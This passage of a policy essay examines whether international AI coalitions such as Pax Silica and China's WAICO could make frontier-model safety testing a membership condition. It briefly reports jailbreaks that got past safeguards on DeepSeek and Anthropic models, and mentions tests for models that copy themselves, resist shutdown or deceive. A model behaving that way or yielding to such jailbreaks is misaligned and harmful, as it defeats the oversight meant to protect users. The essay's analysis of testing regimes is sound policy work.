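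The published evidence is consistent with the view that China's security assessments are not equivalent to testing for severe risks. Approval shows that a service met a content standard, and a model could be approved without being tested for any severe risk. DeepSeek's chatbot had already been through the Chinese procedure when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

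The results call for caution because the testers ran a downloaded copy of the model, without the filters in DeepSeek's own app, which Chinese officials would have examined too. The institute also belongs to a government that is competing with China, so a repeat by testers from a third country such as Singapore would be more persuasive.

As of November 2026, a coalition should reach the third verdict and offer the second. It should also publish what China would have to add, so the decision does not look final. In the meantime, members could test China's open-weight models themselves without Beijing's permission, though only after release.

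### Beijing's objection and the talks with Washington

China might not apply to join an AI coalition. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a declaration on AI supply chains by the United States and nine partners. She said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026). China has said much the same since it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and it prefers bodies that any state can join, such as the planned World AI Cooperation Organization.

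Beijing could fairly call a testing condition a pretext if the founders had written it after looking at China's rules or had exempted themselves from a compulsory duty. That objection would be much weaker if the founders had already met the same five requirements. Beijing also requires foreign AI services to pass an assessment, and the Interim Measures let the CAC arrange to have those that fall short blocked. Beijing can therefore hardly argue that a condition on market access is unfair in principle.

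The U.S. and Chinese governments have discussed testing directly but have achieved little so far. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposed system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

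The clearest reference to testing came on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange was to be part of the new dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

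After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a trip that produced mostly agreements to keep talking. Bessent presented a different result as a major achievement, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covers his interview, in which he did not mention test methods. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the military understanding does not appear in any written statement. The incident warning system was not yet working just before the summit.

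The Chinese account is just as general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Events around the summit support his view. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips for Chinese companies, and the day after it, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

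Cyber tests would be a difficult starting point for the exchange of best practices, if it happens, because each side would learn what the other's models can attack. China also requires companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, so American officials would worry about what happens to any weakness a shared test uncovers. Biological tests raise a similar problem because the test questions can help someone build a weapon.

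Loss-of-control tests look easier to share. Neither government gains if the other's developers fail to notice that a model copies itself or resists shutdown. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests for self-replication and deception. American and Chinese testers could run each other's tests on an open-weight model and compare the results, without either side revealing secrets or recognising the other's approvals.

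## Coalitions that ask for no testing

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, does not require its members to test models. Its declaration prompted Beijing's complaint about closed AI groupings in November 2026. China's coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), does not appear to require testing either, judging by its published aims.

### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. Reports differ on the first signatories. VOA names Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as the American partners, while Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій* also includes Britain. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting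 allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By late June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members, including the EU, India and Kazakhstan.

The State Department does not appear to have published admission criteria for Pax Silica, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) concludes that Washington chose states for what they add to the supply chain. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors. Australia has critical minerals, Israel and Britain have niches in chip design, and the Emirates and Qatar have energy and money to invest. At least three members have committed sovereign wealth funds. The Atlantic Council expected later members to fill particular gaps too.

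The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The Dutch attended the first summit but did not sign, and they stayed out for a while despite continued American overtures before appearing on the June list. While Washington was trying to persuade them to join, it had little bargaining power to make safety testing a condition of entry.

The founders included frontier models among their areas of cooperation, and in the *Pax Silica Declaration* they recognised that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security. But by trusted partners they meant countries and suppliers committed to fair market practices. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". That would take longer if each member tested every new American model before its companies could deploy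 it.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing that two things need protection. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration in full.

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They count as sensitive if theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks.
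- **Critical infrastructure** covers the physical and digital systems beneath those supply chains, such as ports, communications networks and energy supply, where disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

The signatories attached only light duties to these definitions. They affirmed that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor" and that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies," so each government still applies its own laws. They set no minimum standard, deadline or penalty, and appointed nobody to check compliance.

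A frontier model could count as a sensitive technology, since it is software that criminals could use. The signatories, though, were mostly concerned with keeping technology from people who would misuse it. Members would have reason to act together if thieves stole the weights of a model that could take over corporate networks, but the declaration would give them no agreed way to find out what the model could do before its developer published those weights.

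They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The security and resilience group could take up testing, though the pro-innovation group might oppose it.

### The June directive

Membership of Pax Silica did not protect anyone's access to American models. When the US government cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Japan, South Korea and Britain lost access too. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that the EU and several European governments joined the coalition while the ban was still in force.

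The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. He required a licence for any export, including to foreign nationals inside the United States, and relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the department had reportedly never used this way. Export lawyers doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access.

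A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval before releasing it on 9 June. Three days after the release, the government banned foreign access to the model. Officials had learned of a jailbreak that got around its cyber safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

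A government should be able to act on a weakness that testers missed. But if the source is right, a country that bought Fable 5 because American officials had approved it could have relied on that approval for only three days. The directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). A coalition that wanted members to rely on each other's tests would need a slower procedure for such cases, with notice to the other members, a quick retest and a limit on how long access could stay suspended.

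### What happened to the "trusted partners"

On the sidelines of the G7 summit in Evian, France, held from 15 to 17 June, delegates and Lutnick discussed a scheme that would exempt a few "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* quoted a diplomatic source saying that the partners could be countries or companies. The scheme was reportedly meant to help them build stronger cyber defences. Nobody published criteria for choosing them, and the sources did not mention testing.

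Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron argued the scheme was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment. However, The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders' joint statement only asked officials to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

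On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. But these were about 100 organisations in the United States that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, he lifted the controls on both models, though the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Lifting the controls removed the immediate need for a G7 scheme, and no government appears to have set one up since.

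The phrase also appears in President Trump's order on testing, signed two weeks before the summit. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no selection criteria either. In October, Conner still could not tell in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the order's unpublished framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

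Allies might well accept stricter terms if those terms were predictable. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for technology, told Axios that partners should help design the controls, rather than have them imposed, so that everyone applied similar standards.

### A coalition led by company heads' ideas

At a working lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the G7 leaders to form a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. The lunch was closed to the press, so accounts rely on unnamed participants and company briefings. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that Amodei wanted structured access to frontier models, a trade framework for chips that excludes China, and joint responses to cyber, bioterrorism and intelligence risks. His proposal resembles O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, except that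 O'Keefe would admit most states willing to accept the rules.

OpenAI's Sam Altman came closer to a testing condition by proposing an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he later wrote in the Financial Times in favour of a US-led forum that certifies countries, which is similar to the jurisdictional certification of Trager and colleagues. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome.

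Amodei had already proposed compulsory testing, but within a single country. His June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent testing of models above a compute threshold and for the government to have the power to block or reverse their release. The tests would cover cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Abroad, he wanted democracies to coordinate their regulation, share chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries.

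Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, supported the domestic half and objected to the international half. He argued that a weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, so inspectors need to see where the risks are, including in rival countries. He also argued that states are more likely to obey rules they helped write, and said that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits. He wanted a UN General Assembly process on verification and a body, not belonging to any one coalition, with authority to certify the most dangerous systems.

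Ryan is right that a coalition without China would leave out a major group of developers, and that political trust is a poor guide to where testers should look. He partly acknowledges a difficulty with his remedy. Universal membership would not give inspectors access to an American or Chinese laboratory if its government refused, and in 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Since most leading developers are American, Amodei's proposed law would initially subject more frontier models to testing than either man's international plan.

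Pax Silica, the existing US-led coalition, does not follow Amodei's principle. It includes Qatar and the Emirates, both monarchies, because they have energy and capital.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls the signatories founding members and names China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. The article gives no date for the agreement to take effect and no rules for voting, funding or later applicants.

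Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). WAICO gains authority mainly from the number of states that join, whereas Pax Silica selects states for what they can supply.

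A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's proposal with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts. They recorded how each admits members and scored its breadth from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They gave a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly each emphasises several principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

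orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Body or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| The Network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

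Guey and colleagues concluded that no established body shared WAICO's combination of membership open to any sovereign state, no values test and a focus on development. The closest match was China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration without an organization behind it. They rated WAICO's formal structure among the weakest they compared. The July agreement would probably raise that score, since WAICO now has a defined group of founding members.

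The researchers list several limits. Nobody checked whether a second group of coders would give the same scores, they chose the axes themselves, and their fifteen cases are a small part of a field with more than a hundred bodies. They also had to judge WAICO by its stated intentions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, which belongs to China's counterpart to the safety institutes, although they declare no competing interests.

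The index adds rights and safety together, which limits its use for studying testing conditions. A body with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but none for rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2.0, the same as WAICO, so a high score does not show that a body neglects safety. The entry codes are also debatable, since the study treats the Network as open to states with shared values although its members have never published admission criteria.

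The study has no code for testing as an entry rule. Its closest code is a capability requirement, which it assigns only to the OECD's AI principles.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would set no political conditions, that its members would be mostly developing countries, and that few would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies. The reported terms fit the first prediction, and the few members named so far broadly fit the second. Checking the third would require the full list of 29.

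### Could they add a testing condition later?

Pax Silica would lose useful members under either obvious version of a testing requirement. If it required membership in the Network, India, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates would have to leave the group that signed in San Francisco, and the coalition would lose their chip designers, engineers, energy and capital. If it required a national law that makes developers test models, the United States and Britain would not qualify.

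Requiring testing only of new members would avoid losing current ones, but it would exempt the governments with the most to test. Tying the requirement to a new benefit looks more practical. The Atlantic Council notes that signatories get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, and suggests that common standards would make those products easier to export. Members could agree to accept a shared set of severe-risk tests in place of separate national checks. American companies would then have a commercial reason to support testing, and no current member would have to leave. The US government would have to share more of its test results with other governments than it does now.

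The trusted-partners idea would be the easiest to combine with testing, because it was meant to decide who could safely use a dangerous model. A government could qualify by showing that it can protect the model, test it and report weaknesses to the developer. Companies would need separate criteria, since they can secure a model but cannot legislate. The main drawback would be delay for banks and hospitals that need better cyber defences, so they should get supervised access while their governments qualify.

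WAICO could hardly require testing for entry without abandoning its promise to admit any sovereign state. It could instead require testing after entry from members whose companies train frontier models, and train officials from other members. Some of Xi's 5,000 training places could go to future evaluators. Most of the burden would fall on China, because it would have to extend its security assessments beyond forbidden content to severe risks.

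The same is true of Pax Silica, where a duty to test domestic frontier models would fall mainly on American companies. Each coalition's leader could therefore start by requiring tests from its own developers without asking much of other members. Governments that supply minerals or add to the number of members have little reason to demand such testing. A coalition that imposed heavy duties on them might lose some to the other coalition, and Kazakhstan already belongs to both.
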